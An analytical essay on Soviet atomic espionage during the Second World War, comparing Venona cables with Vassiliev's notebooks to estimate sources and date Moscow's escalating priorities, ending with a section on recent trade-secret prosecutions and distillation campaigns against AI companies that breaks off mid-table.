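| Engelbert Broda | December 1942 | 1943 | 1953 | 11 | 2009 |
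| Russell McNutt | By February 1944 | 2009 | 2009 | 65 | 2009 |
| George Koval | August 1944 | 1954 | About 1954 | 10 | 2007 |
| Theodore Hall | October 1944 | By 1951 | By 1951 | Up to 7 | 1995 |
| David Greenglass | Late 1944 | 1950 | 1950 | 6 | 1950 |
| Oscar Seborer | By 1945 | 1954 | 1955 | 10 | 2019 |

Some of these dates are approximate. The date for Cairncross is the year he confessed to MI5 that he had spied from 1936 to 1951, according to Markson (2025), *The civil servant who spied for the Soviet Union for 15 years*. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951 and may have identified him in 1950.

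The shares of the ten who were known by the end of each year are:

- **1945:** 20 percent to investigators and none to the public.
- **1950:** 40 percent to investigators, or 50 percent if the FBI had already identified Hall, and 40 percent to the public.
- **1995:** 90 percent to investigators and 60 percent to the public.
- **2009:** 100 percent to investigators and 90 percent to the public.

If identification required proof, Broda's date would move to 2009 and the investigators' share for 1995 would fall to 80 percent. The shares also depend on who is in the table. Joseph Weinberg, a Berkeley physicist, is not in it because the Army removed him before he learned any important secrets. An FBI microphone had recorded him in 1943 describing his work to a Communist Party organizer, so including him would raise the investigators' share for 1945 to 27 percent. If the table instead included Melita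 Norwood, the London secretary whom investigators had not yet identified, that share would fall to 18 percent.

The median lag was about nine years, so investigators typically identified a source well after the war, when he had left the bomb program or, like Fuchs, had already handed over his most valuable material. The true median is probably longer, because the table leaves out any sources who are still unknown, and their lags would now exceed eighty years. Their omission is also why the investigators' share reaches 100 percent in 2009.

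## How many atomic sources there were and who remains unidentified

At least twelve people with access to the atomic programs supplied information that reached Soviet intelligence. Ten of them are in the table of detection times above. The other two are the London secretary Melita Norwood and the Columbia physicist whose gossip reached the KGB in November 1941. The New York station told Moscow that he was Davrun Wittenberg, Harold Urey's chief assistant, in a telegram that Vassiliev summarized.

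The total depends on who counts as a source. At least ten other people served as couriers, recruiters or go-betweens, and including them would bring the total to 22. Harry Gold, Lona Cohen, Saville Sax and Zalmond Franklin (CHAP, to whom Clarence Hiskey described the bomb in 1942) carried messages or material. Julius Rosenberg, Ruth Greenglass, the journalist Sergei Kurnakov (BEK) and Engelbert Broda's friend EDITH helped recruit sources. Isidore Needleman and the doctor who heard Wittenberg's gossip acted as go-betweens.

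Counting everyone the KGB hoped to recruit would distort the total much more. In a February 1944 report on atomic espionage, the KGB proposed pursuing J. Robert Oppenheimer and his brother Frank, and noted that it had already approved Frank's recruitment. This approval shows only that the KGB wanted to recruit him. Robert had three cover names in KGB papers from 1944 and 1945: CHESTER, CHEMIST and YEW. According to the Wilson Center's index, the KGB dropped CHESTER after realizing that a Communist Party official already had it. A count of cover names would include Robert three times, though the KGB was still looking for a way to reach him.

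Unwitting sources are harder to classify, because the same person could unknowingly help one service while willingly working for the other. In October 1943 Hiskey told Franklin that he was moving to Chicago as one of five directors of the project, with $1.5 million to spend. The KGB planned to use him "without his knowledge" to plant an agent there, but by then he was almost certainly working for Arthur Adams of the GRU.

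A source's status could also change. In November 1944 the KGB still described Russell McNutt as unwitting. Anatoly Yakovlev, the officer who handled the atomic agents, first met him on 11 March 1945 and then saw him every two weeks. McNutt had presumably realized by then that his information was going to the Soviets.

### The KGB's own lists

Three KGB documents name groups of people who helped with atomic espionage. The February 1944 report lists four: REST (Fuchs), FOGEL (McNutt), CHAP (Franklin) and ERIC (Broda). The New York station's letter of 19 March 1945 lists five agents: CHARLES (Fuchs again), BIR, MLAD (Hall), CALIBER (Greenglass) and PERSIAN (McNutt again). Klehr and Haynes used the third document, a 1947 message, to identify Oscar Seborer. In it, Moscow regretted that MLAD, CALIBER and GODSEND (Seborer) had all moved to other jobs.

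BIR was Alfred Slack, whom the KGB had sent to Oak Ridge at the end of December 1944. Yet on 9 February 1945 Moscow urged New York to get McNutt to move there because the KGB had no agents at the site. Either Moscow had lost track of Slack or it did not count him until he reported something. New York put Slack on its list less than six weeks later, although it repeatedly failed to contact him at Oak Ridge. He may never have supplied any atomic information, so he is not among the twelve.

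These lists make it possible to test how many known helpers the codebreakers found:

| Person | February 1944 | March 1945 | 1947 | In the decrypted cables | Named by codebreakers or the FBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | REST | CHARLES | – | Yes | Yes |
| Russell McNutt | FOGEL | PERSIAN | – | Yes | No |
| Zalmond Franklin | CHAP | – | – | Yes | In one cable |
| Engelbert Broda | ERIC | – | – | No | No |
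| Alfred Slack | – | BIR | – | Yes | No |
| Theodore Hall | – | MLAD | MLAD | Yes | Yes |
| David Greenglass | – | CALIBER | CALIBER | Yes | Yes |
| Oscar Seborer | – | – | GODSEND | No | No |

Apart from Franklin, who was a courier, the lists contain seven people inside the atomic programs. Five of them appear in the cables. The codebreakers could tell that four were connected with atomic work, and they or the FBI correctly identified three.

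A small error may have kept analysts from recognizing Franklin as CHAP, whom they never identified. They identified him as CHEN in a telegram of May 1944, from what it said about his family. The Wilson Center suspects that CHEN was a slip for CHEP, the Russian form of CHAP.

Broda's cover name could mislead in the opposite way. An ERIC does appear in the American cables, but as an unidentified GRU contact and as Leona Franey, a librarian at Bell Aircraft. (Analysts later decided that Franey's cover name was really ERICA.)

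Two people on the lists, Broda and Seborer, are missing from the cables. The codebreakers could read very little from England, where Broda worked, or from 1945, when the KGB set up Seborer's group. The cables do include everyone on the lists who worked for the New York station in 1944, although the codebreakers read only 48.6 percent of its telegrams to Moscow for that year. If the readable telegrams were a random sample, a person mentioned in one telegram would have had a 49 percent chance of appearing in the translations. The chance would have been 86 percent for someone mentioned in three telegrams and 96 percent for someone mentioned in five (1 − 0.514^5).

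Benson reached a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. He guessed that the 1944 traffic contained almost all the cover names of the KGB's agents in New York and San Francisco, and assumed that most New York spies of 1942 were still active then. The lists support him for 1944, but his reasoning doesn't hold for 1945, when the codebreakers read only 4.2 percent of New York's telegrams. An agent mentioned in five telegrams that year had only about a 19 percent chance of appearing in a translation. The cables are therefore a good guide to New York's agents in 1944 but a very poor one to agents who started later.

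The KGB's lists are not complete either. Vassiliev's summary of the November 1944 plan names only Broda and Fuchs as atomic agents in England. It does not mention Norwood, whose atomic documents Moscow praised ten months later. She may not have started supplying them by then, or the KGB may have left her out.

### The known sources

The table below gives the twelve, with the places where they had access to atomic work or to official discussion of it.

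| Source | Service | Where | Evidence that identifies the person as a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Cairncross | KGB | Lord Hankey's office, London | Notebooks; he admitted spying but denied passing atomic information |
| Klaus Fuchs | GRU, then KGB | Birmingham, New York, Los Alamos | Cables, confession, notebooks |
| Davrun Wittenberg (unwitting) | KGB | Columbia University | Notebooks |
| Clarence Hiskey | GRU | Columbia, Chicago | Army surveillance and searches, notebooks |
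| Alan Nunn May | GRU | Britain, Montreal | Gouzenko's documents, confession |
| Engelbert Broda | KGB | Cambridge | Notebooks; MI5 had suspected him |
| Melita Norwood | KGB | London | A cable about TINA, whom historians identify as Norwood |
| Russell McNutt (unwitting at first) | KGB | Kellex, New York | Notebooks; cables under his cover names |
| George Koval | GRU | Oak Ridge, Dayton | Russian government statement, FBI file |
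| Theodore Hall | KGB | Los Alamos | Cable with his real name, notebooks |
| David Greenglass | KGB | Los Alamos | Confession, cables, notebooks |
| Oscar Seborer | KGB, perhaps GRU earlier | Oak Ridge, Los Alamos | FBI informant's reports matched with notebooks |

Seven of the twelve worked only for the KGB and three only for the GRU. Fuchs worked for both, and Seborer may have. Four had been at Los Alamos. None is known to have worked at Hanford, the plutonium site. That could mean the Soviets had no source there, or that nobody has found one.

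The evidence is much stronger for some of these people than for others. Fuchs, May and Greenglass confessed, and the KGB's New York station gave Moscow Hall's real name. The evidence is weakest for Wittenberg, since it consists of one telegram reporting what a friend had heard. The KGB does not seem to have considered him a regular source. In February 1944 it listed a senior assistant of Urey's, whom it could approach through the same doctor, among people it still hoped to cultivate.

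The table excludes several borderline cases. Boris Podolsky gave the KGB a paper on separating uranium but never worked on the Manhattan Project. Joseph Weinberg was recorded describing his work to a Communist Party organizer, but the recording does not show that the information went any further. One of Broda's colleagues supplied no information himself but helped the KGB by leaving Broda his key to a library of secret atomic reports when he went to Canada in 1944. The KGB copied the key for Broda, who then passed on every American report in the latest batch.

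The total would rise to 15 with Slack, Weinberg and the stranger who brought a secret document to the Soviets in New York in 1944, or fall to 11 without Wittenberg. A reasonable count of the known sources is therefore between 11 and 15, and disagreements within that range are mostly about definitions.

### The estimate of 245 American agents

Benson's estimate of about 245 American agents in the cables is some twenty times larger because it covers spies of every kind. By his count, analysts had matched cover names to 112 Americans who worked for the KGB, seven for the GRU and three for Soviet naval intelligence. Another three or so naval agents and about 20 KGB agents appear only under their real names. These figures add up to 145, and he suggested adding 100 for the cover names nobody had identified.

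Only three Americans from the table of atomic sources appear as agents in the cables: McNutt, Hall and Greenglass. They make up about 1 percent of the 245, but nearly 5 percent of the translated telegrams that New York sent in 1944 concern atomic espionage. However, many of those telegrams are about Fuchs, who was not an American, and some are about losing touch with him.

The figure of 100 has held up fairly well. The notebooks have since supplied more than 60 of the missing names, including those of Slack, McNutt and Franklin. The number of newly identified American agents is lower, because some people had two cover names and not all were Americans.

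The estimate is much less reliable for the GRU. The GRU and naval intelligence account for only 13 of the 145 agents, or 9 percent. But the GRU was the first or only employer of at least four of the twelve atomic sources: Fuchs, Hiskey, May and Koval. Since the codebreakers read so little of the GRU's traffic, Benson's total is mostly an estimate of the KGB's agents.

Needleman, the lawyer who acted as Seborer's go-between, told the FBI informant Jack Childs that the Soviets had "dozens of apparatuses" in the United States during the war. Klehr and Haynes found this remark in the FBI's files. Needleman was in a position to know about some of the apparatuses, but he gave no list, and he was not talking only about atomic espionage.

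Benson thought a serious estimate would need a database and statistical projections. The Wilson Center's index, last revised in 2014, now provides much of the raw material for both. It gives page references for the cover names in Vassiliev's nine notebooks and in twelve volumes of cables between Moscow and the United States.

### An estimate from two overlapping lists

A standard method for estimating how many people are missing from incomplete lists is capture-recapture, which biologists developed to count animals. They mark the fish in one catch, release them and see what share of a second catch is marked. With two lists of people, the formula is

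N = n1 × n2 / m

where n1 and n2 are the lengths of the lists, m is the number of people on both and N is the estimated total. If the second list contains a certain share of the people on the first, the method assumes that it also contains that share of everybody.

The decrypted cables can serve as the first list and the notebooks as the second. The cables include five people whom the KGB counted as agents inside the American project: Fuchs, McNutt, Slack, Hall and Greenglass. The notebooks include all five and add Seborer. With n1 = 5, n2 = 6 and m = 5, the estimate is 5 × 6 / 5 = 6, which implies that no KGB agent in the American project is missing from both lists.

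That result is less certain than it looks. If the notebooks had only a 55 percent chance of including any given agent, they would still include all five from the cables about one time in twenty (0.55^5 is about 0.05). The six agents in the notebooks would then suggest a true total of about eleven (6 / 0.55). Even if every assumption of the method holds, two such short lists cannot rule out five undiscovered KGB agents.

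The assumptions do not hold for the GRU. Hiskey appears in both the cables and the notebooks, where the KGB called him RAMSAY, so including the GRU raises the lists to six and seven names and the estimate to seven. But adding Koval, who is not known to appear on either list, brings the total to eight. A person with no chance of appearing on either list does not change n1, n2 or m, so the estimate stays the same however many such sources the GRU had.

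The two lists also depend on each other. Vassiliev copied some of the same telegrams that the codebreakers read, and an agent whom New York wrote about constantly was likely to appear in both the cables and his notes. This raises m and so lowers the estimate. Suppose, for example, that there were twelve agents. Six left so many records that each list had a 90 percent chance of including each of them, while the other six left so few that the chance was only 10 percent. On average, each list would contain six names, and about 4.9 would be on both. The formula would give 6 × 6 / 4.9, or about seven agents instead of twelve.

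The capture-recapture estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum for the number of KGB sources, and it is no guide to the number of GRU sources. It would be difficult to fix this by comparing other lists, such as the GRU sources found by Western investigations and those described by Russian writers. The Russian writers could read about cases the West had already made public, and no outsider can check which sources they left out.

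### Who is still unidentified

Even if all the names the notebooks supplied came from the New York lane, at least 250 of its 322 unidentified cover names would still be unexplained. Slack's case shows that an atomic agent can go unrecognized in the cables, but the KGB's lists make it unlikely that the cables contain many more. In March 1945 the New York station was trying to explain to Moscow why it was making slow progress on the bomb. It had good reason to mention every atomic agent it had, and it listed only five.

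The KGB's sources in Britain and Canada are much less certain, because almost all of London's wartime traffic is missing. On 29 November 1942 the London station reported that three young scientists, all secret communists, were leaving for Montreal to work on nuclear fission. Its source was called VERNON. The station wanted to recruit one of the three and arrange a meeting in Canada. Vassiliev's summary of the telegram does not name them, but one may have been Alan Nunn May, who went to the Montreal laboratory. If the KGB recruited either of the others, the decrypts would not help identify him, because they include no KGB traffic between Ottawa and Moscow.

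The NSA has withheld names that might settle one West Coast case. In November 1945 the KGB's San Francisco station reported on a professor who had written a book about atomic energy and had been forbidden to print part of his findings. Paul Nahin, a KGB agent then code-named ERNEST, had permission to meet the professor's collaborators. The NSA removed the names of the professor and an engineer, and another professor's name is lost in a gap of 67 code groups. The professor who wrote the book may have been talking freely to people he trusted, without knowing that one of them would report to the KGB.

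The largest gap concerns the GRU. Adams visited Chicago at least eight times before Hiskey moved there, and nobody has established whom he was meeting. One possible lead is AESCULAPIUS, an unidentified GRU agent whose wife had some connection with the University of Chicago and with technical or scientific work. The Wilson Center's collection of GRU cables mentions the couple on the same page as ACHILLES, who was probably Adams. The university ran the Manhattan Project's reactor research, but it also employed many other scientists. The connection makes the couple worth investigating but doesn't show that either had atomic secrets.

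Adams may also have had a source at Oak Ridge. When the FBI secretly searched his New York apartment in 1944, it found notes on experiments at Oak Ridge. Klehr and Haynes suggest the notes could have come from Koval or Seborer. Koval did not arrive at Oak Ridge until August 1944, so any older notes must have come from someone else. Seborer had been there since 1943, but Hiskey could also have heard about the experiments from colleagues in Chicago.

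In August 1944, Moscow asked about a top secret document from an unknown visitor, the only probable source whom the KGB itself could not name. Other sources had confirmed the document's contents. The visitor was not Hall, who first approached the Soviets in October. The station had apparently not recruited the visitor by March 1945, because other documents explain how all five agents on its list from that month came to work for the KGB.

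Even the location of the visit is slightly uncertain. Moscow wrote that the visitor went to the "factory", which the Wilson Center's index gives as a cover name for the Soviet trading company Amtorg. But a New York letter in the same file uses the word for the consulate, where Sax went that October to deliver Hall's report. The visitor may be someone already in the table, perhaps a GRU source who went to the wrong office, or a project employee who never returned. Historians know of the visit because Moscow complained about how little New York had reported.

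## How well changing Soviet priorities can be reconstructed

Moscow could prioritize atomic espionage by ordering its stations to collect information, assigning officers to the work, recruiting sources and obtaining material. These activities left different records and changed at different times between 1941 and 1945.

Orders are the most direct evidence of what Moscow wanted, but assigning an officer was a bigger commitment than sending a telegram, because the KGB had so few officers. Pavel Pastelnyak, cover name LUKA, sent the November 1941 telegram about Harold Urey. According to *White Notebook No.1* (Vassiliev, 2007), he had served in the Soviet border troops and came to New York in 1939 to organize security at an exhibition. The KGB then unexpectedly kept him on as deputy station chief. By August 1943, the KGB had an engineer, Leonid Kvasnikov, in charge of its atomic work in the United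 States. Kvasnikov had known about the subject since at least April 1942, when a superior in Moscow sent him the New York station's report on Clarence Hiskey and asked to discuss it.

### The four indicators from 1941 to 1945

| Date | Indicator | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1941 | Source | Fuchs starts spying for the GRU in Britain | GRU cable, notebooks |
| Autumn 1941 | Material | Reports on the British project reach Moscow | Russian state papers, notebooks |
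| November 1941 | Order | Moscow asks London to check the rumor about Urey | Notebooks |
| April 1942 | Order | Moscow sends New York seven questions about a uranium bomb | Notebooks |
| November 1942 | Order, officer | Moscow tells the London station chief to work on uranium personally | Notebooks |
| January 1943 | Source | Broda agrees to report regularly from Cambridge | Notebooks |
| June 1943 | Material | New York sends QUANTUM's paper on separating uranium | Cables |
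| July 1943 | Order | Moscow wants QUANTUM to get a job in the American project | Notebooks |
| August 1943 | Officers | The bomb becomes the main task of senior technical officers in London and New York | Notebooks |
| February 1944 | Sources, material | Fuchs and McNutt supply papers in New York | Cables, notebooks |
| March 1944 | Material | Broda supplies an American design, evidently for a reactor | Notebooks |
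| June–August 1944 | Material | About 4,900 pages from Arthur Adams reach Soviet officials | Russian papers |
| August 1944 | Source | The US Army sends Koval to Oak Ridge | FBI file, Russian statement |
| October–December 1944 | Sources | Hall volunteers and Greenglass agrees to help | Cables, notebooks, confession |
| June 1945 | Material | Fuchs hands over a bomb design; London empties Norwood's office of atomic reports | Notebooks, confession |
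| Autumn 1945 | Officers | A KGB department proposes new stations for atomic work | Notebooks |
| October 1945 | Order | Moscow suspends contact with its best American agents | Notebooks |

The KGB's New York station received orders before it obtained the information. The plan for its officers came in August 1943, 16 months after the seven questions, and the first papers from Fuchs came 22 months after the questions. Fuchs handed over the design in June 1945, 38 months after the questions. Eight people are known to have supplied atomic information from inside the American project, but only Davrun Wittenberg and Hiskey certainly did so before 1944.

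In Britain, by contrast, Fuchs and John Cairncross were supplying information before Moscow sent the London station any detailed order, and their reports helped create the demand for more. The London station also sent Moscow information about American work long before the New York station had good sources. For example, in March 1944 Engelbert Broda supplied a design that the British had received through an official exchange and that he considered exceptionally valuable. The arrival of American sources is therefore a poor guide to when Moscow started learning about the American project.

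Recruitment dates can also mislead about when Soviet priorities changed. The KGB recruited Melita Norwood in 1935, years before anyone was building an atomic bomb. She became an atomic source because her employer took on metallurgical work for the atomic project. Vassiliev recorded that by June 1945 the KGB had taken more than 35 atomic reports from her office, along with scientific correspondence.

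The volume of material is also a poor measure of effort. The GRU got 4,900 pages from one officer, Adams, in a summer, while the Soviet atomic laboratory held about 3,000 pages of KGB material in the autumn of 1945, after four years of deliveries. But page counts include a lot of padding. In March 1942 Moscow complained that a single mailing from New York had contained 1,540 pages of agent material, 45 percent of it newspaper information.

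### How far one kind of record can mislead

The earliest readable atomic cable from an American station is 19 months later than the first report in Vassiliev's notes on the KGB's atomic file. The size of the error varies greatly from one event to another:

| Event | Date in the notebooks | First sign in the American cables | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York reports on a possible atomic bomb | 24 November 1941 | 21 June 1943 | 19 months |
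| The KGB takes an interest in Hiskey | April 1942 | May 1944 | 25 months |
| Moscow sends New York a detailed atomic order | 5 April 1942 | February 1945 | 34 months |
| Moscow wants Byron Darling (HURON) to approach Chicago scientists | 22 November 1943 | 21 March 1945 | 16 months |
| The KGB takes over Fuchs | By 29 January 1944 | 9 February 1944 | 11 days |
| Hall approaches the KGB | 23 October 1944 | 11 November 1944 | 19 days |

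The cables date New York's new sources of 1944 to within three weeks. Moscow's orders, and anything from before mid-1943, appear in them more than a year late. A historian using only the cables would therefore see sources appear before orders, and might conclude that Moscow became interested because its agents had succeeded.

The decryptions miss the start of Soviet atomic espionage. *New York KGB Station ▬ Moscow Center Cables, 1941-42* (Haynes, 2010) includes only one telegram from 1941, which Pastelnyak sent on 16 November, eight days before his telegram about Urey. Its legible text mentions a meeting at somebody's apartment, but more than 230 code groups are missing. The first telegram in *San Francisco KGB Station ▬ Moscow Center Cables, 1943-46* (Haynes, 2010) dates from 20 October 1943, ten months after that station suggested a geneticist who knew J. Robert Oppenheimer.

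Early readers of Venona had even less to work with. The index in The Black Vault's *The VENONA Documents, March 1945* shows that the NSA first released an incomplete version of the telegram about HURON's trip to Chicago. A fuller version came out later, with a title that named two atomic project scientists, Goldsmith and Gregory Breit.

Other records are misleading in different ways. Vassiliev's notes on the atomic file begin more than three months after the GRU's London cable about Fuchs, and they cover the GRU only where its work involved the KGB. The Soviet government's decrees are the most misleading. The 1942 uranium order did not mention intelligence, so the decrees alone would suggest that atomic espionage became a state priority in August 1945, 40 months after Moscow sent its questions to New York.

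### What historians changed their minds about

In the mid-1990s, American government historians had the cables but very few of the KGB's internal papers. Benson and Warner described the KGB's atomic operation as "a shift in collection emphasis". In their view, Moscow had previously valued the United States mainly for information useful against Germany, but now saw it as a rival and even a threat. They did not date the shift, but the notebooks have since provided dates, which suggest that it happened in several steps over more than a year.

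In 1996, Benson and Warner also counted at least four Soviet agents at Los Alamos: Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass and FOGEL. Historians still count four, but they have replaced FOGEL with Oscar Seborer, whom the cables do not mention. FOGEL was Russell McNutt, who worked in New York and never went to Los Alamos.

The new identification of QUANTUM as Boris Podolsky, who worked outside the Allied program, matters more for timing. It makes Fuchs, in February 1944, the first source inside the program to appear in New York's cables.

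There now seems to be much more reason to doubt Benson and Warner's claim, made in the 1990s, that Stalin gave his intelligence officers four tasks in America, including collecting information about progress toward an atomic weapon. Their source was the 1991 article in which Vladimir Chikov introduced "Perseus". Chikov claimed that Stalin set the tasks in front of Vasily Zarubin, the KGB's new chief in the United States, which would date them to autumn 1941. But Lavrenty Beria did not send Stalin his memorandum on the bomb until October 1942, and Zarubin's own list of the tasks he received, which Vassiliev copied, does not mention atomic weapons.

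Both generations of historians reached the same main conclusion about results, that the KGB's productive sources at Los Alamos date from 1944. The notebooks added evidence of how dissatisfied Moscow had been before then. Haynes and Klehr found Vassiliev's version more plausible wherever his notes and American counterintelligence disagreed about a cover name. But most of those corrections concern who the agents were, and they do not show that historians had misjudged when the agents became active.

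### Opportunity and intent

Much of the growth in New York's atomic sources in 1944 was due to luck, although it looks like the result of a campaign. Hall volunteered, Britain sent Fuchs to the United States, and the US Army posted Greenglass to Los Alamos.

Even the network that recruited Greenglass began with aims other than atomic espionage. Zarubin described Julius Rosenberg's group as three young communist engineers in war production. He moved them to an officer for technical intelligence because their previous handler, Jacob Golos, had too little time for them. They soon supplied valuable material, but Zarubin's account does not connect them with the bomb.

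Of the five agents whom the Soviet station in New York listed in March 1945, the least useful were McNutt and Alfred Slack, the two who had taken atomic jobs at Soviet urging.

A count of recruitments would also leave out Soviet operations that produced no sources. In June 1945 the Soviet Academy of Sciences celebrated its 220th anniversary and invited foreign scientists. The KGB was most interested in three Americans: Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Arthur Compton, who had directed the Chicago laboratory. It assigned a major to get to know the guests during excursions and entertainments, and planned to study their politics and research. None of the three Americans came. Churchill stopped eight British scientists from going, according to information from Guy Burgess, a Soviet agent in London. KGB officers took the absences as further proof of how important the bomb was to both governments.

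### How the bomb ranked among other targets

Vassiliev's notes on the New York station's general correspondence suggest that the bomb was not the KGB's main concern in 1941. On 27 November 1941, three days after Pastelnyak's telegram about Urey, Moscow wrote to Zarubin about agents in the White House and Cabinet departments. It wanted the station to study how useful every agent could be against Germany. Vassiliev's notes on the "Enormous" file can make the bomb look like the main concern from 1941 because that file was about the bomb.

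On 24 June 1942, eleven weeks after the seven questions about uranium, Moscow sent New York another seven. They covered the following subjects:

- Washington's latest agreement with Moscow, and who opposed it.
- Preparations for a second front in Europe.
- American arms deliveries under the Lend-Lease program.
- Churchill's talks with Roosevelt.
- Plans for postwar Europe, especially the Soviet borders.
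- The activities of isolationists and others whom Moscow considered subversive.
- American intelligence work against the Soviet Union.

Zarubin's 1944 memorandum on his time in the United States supports the same conclusion. Three of his four principal tasks concerned Germany and occupied Europe. The fourth was to recruit agents for political, economic and technical information and to sort out Golos's network.

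These papers do not prove that the bomb ranked low. Kvasnikov's technical branch, which the CIA describes as a sub-residency within the New York consulate, was partly separate and may have received its orders in letters that went into other files. Vassiliev also copied only part of the general file. But the papers do count against Haynes's claim, in his 2017 interview, that Moscow made the bomb a leading priority for the New York office within months of hearing about it. The order of April 1942 expressed "great interest" in uranium but did not rank it against anything else. The August 1943 plan called the bomb the main priority, but only for the officers in charge of scientific and technical intelligence.

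A direct comparison between subjects is better evidence, and the New York station made one on 19 March 1945. It told Moscow that on the bomb it needed "at least as much quality material as we have on Air or radars", and called this a minimum. The station therefore wanted its atomic work to at least match its work on aviation and radar, but had not yet achieved this, even with five agents.

This comparison leaves out political intelligence, and it comes from a passage in which the New York station was admitting its problems to a critical headquarters. The station had good reason to set itself an ambitious goal but less reason to understate what it had already collected, so its admission about results is more reliable than the goal.

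### Hindsight, praise and blame

The KGB responded slowly in 1942, but its officers did not yet know that the bomb would work, and they had to judge reports that mixed facts with alarming errors. Hiskey, for example, reportedly thought that the bomb might melt buildings for hundreds of miles around and that Germany might be ready to use it. In November 1944, Moscow was still receiving contradictory reports about German progress.

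Hindsight also affects explanations of Moscow's motives. The wartime papers do not clearly show that atomic espionage marked the start of rivalry with the United States, though that idea fits the Cold War that followed. In August 1943 Pavel Fitin, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, expected the research to matter mainly after the war and stressed its economic importance. A year later the New York station told Rosenberg how important atomic work was in "the final, decisive year of the war". The station may have been trying to motivate him, so its remark is weak evidence of Moscow's reasons. But neither document describes the United States as an enemy.

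Haynes and Klehr rightly point out that the KGB did not write its internal papers for the public, but they also accept that officials distort documents to promote or protect themselves. For example, after Hall hinted at his spying to a colleague, Kvasnikov attributed the lapse to Hall's youth, inexperience and lack of training, while Moscow blamed Anatoly Yakovlev.

For the same reason, a harsher complaint from Moscow about the New York station's results does not necessarily mean that the bomb had become more important. A change in an officer's duties or a new list of questions is better evidence, because each is an action Moscow took.

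### Which claims about escalation hold up

In this table, a claim is "firm" if at least two kinds of record support it. "Probable" claims fit the dated documents but depend on an incomplete file or an inference. "Unsupported" claims may be true, but the available evidence does not establish them.

| Claim | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow was asking its stations about a uranium bomb by April 1942 | Firm | The notebooks and Russian state papers agree |
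| The KGB gained most of its known sources inside the American project in 1944 | Firm | Cables, notebooks and confessions agree |
| Soviet interest stayed high when agent contacts fell in late 1945 | Firm | The KGB planned to expand, and Beria sent a mission to Niels Bohr |
| The KGB increased its effort in steps between April 1942 and August 1943 | Probable | The notebooks date three steps, but Vassiliev copied only part of the file |
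| Soviet scientists' requests caused part of that increase | Probable | Moscow's order to London came a day after Igor Kurchatov's first assessment |
| The bomb was the KGB's top technical target in the United States from August 1943 | Probable | One plan ranks it first, and New York's letter of March 1945 is consistent with that |
| The bomb was a leading priority for the whole New York station in 1942 | Unsupported | The general letters from that year concern politics and the war |
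| Stalin ordered the collection of atomic intelligence in autumn 1941 | Unsupported | The claim comes from Chikov, and Beria's memorandum came a year later |
| More atomic cables in 1944 prove that the KGB was trying harder | Unsupported | The cables are too few and the readable sample is uneven |
| Moscow escalated because it saw the United States as a rival | Unsupported | None of the orders Vassiliev copied gives this reason |

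New documents could change the claim of gradual escalation more easily than the other claims. If a page that Vassiliev did not copy contained a strongly worded order from the summer of 1942, the main increase would have to be dated a year earlier.

These grades apply mainly to the KGB. Russian documents firmly establish that the GRU was interested by 1942, but they do not show how many officers it assigned or whether it later gave the work higher priority. Adams's large deliveries in 1944 might reflect new orders from Moscow, or only the access his sources happened to have.

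## What this implies for judging the targeting of AI labs today

Historians could date the KGB's growing interest in the bomb because they eventually saw its orders, which it issued well before it had most of its American sources. The public has no comparable orders to target the companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). The evidence from 2025 and 2026 consists of court cases, the companies' own reports, press stories and government warnings.

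### Prosecutions

The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he took thousands of pages of confidential files, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files concerned the hardware and software of the data centers where Google trains large AI models. Google did not learn of his ties to other companies until December 2023, about 19 months after the first theft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies*. Google then cut off his access, found evidence of the thefts and went to the FBI.

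In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria let the theft convictions stand, though he called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that the defense had argued that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the files.

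On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Officials can impose sanctions without meeting a criminal court's standard of proof, so the sanctions are not new evidence that Beijing was behind the thefts.

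The trial is good evidence about Google's security because it established what Ding took and when. It did not establish that any government had asked for the material, so it is poor evidence about China's priorities.

Other recent cases are even less informative about espionage by states. In February 2026 federal prosecutors charged three Silicon Valley engineers with conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies, and accused them of moving confidential data to unauthorized places, including Iran, according to the US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. But the Google secrets concerned a phone processor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026). In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former researcher, Xuechen Li, alleging that Li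 stole secrets to take to its American rival OpenAI. xAI said that Li had admitted the theft in writing, Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports. An AI developer's secrets are valuable to its competitors, so a theft alone does not point to a foreign government.

### Distillation and the companies' reports

Most of the public evidence concerns distillation, in which a developer sends many questions or tasks to a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" model to produce similar answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about competitors who distill somebody else's model without permission.

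Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, does not sell access to it in China. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how resellers spread such traffic over many accounts and mixed it with ordinary requests. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

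Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes further campaigns to seven Chinese developers. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect its customers' exchanges. Anthropic gave figures for the other five, and the daily averages below follow from them:

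| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September figure | Average per day |
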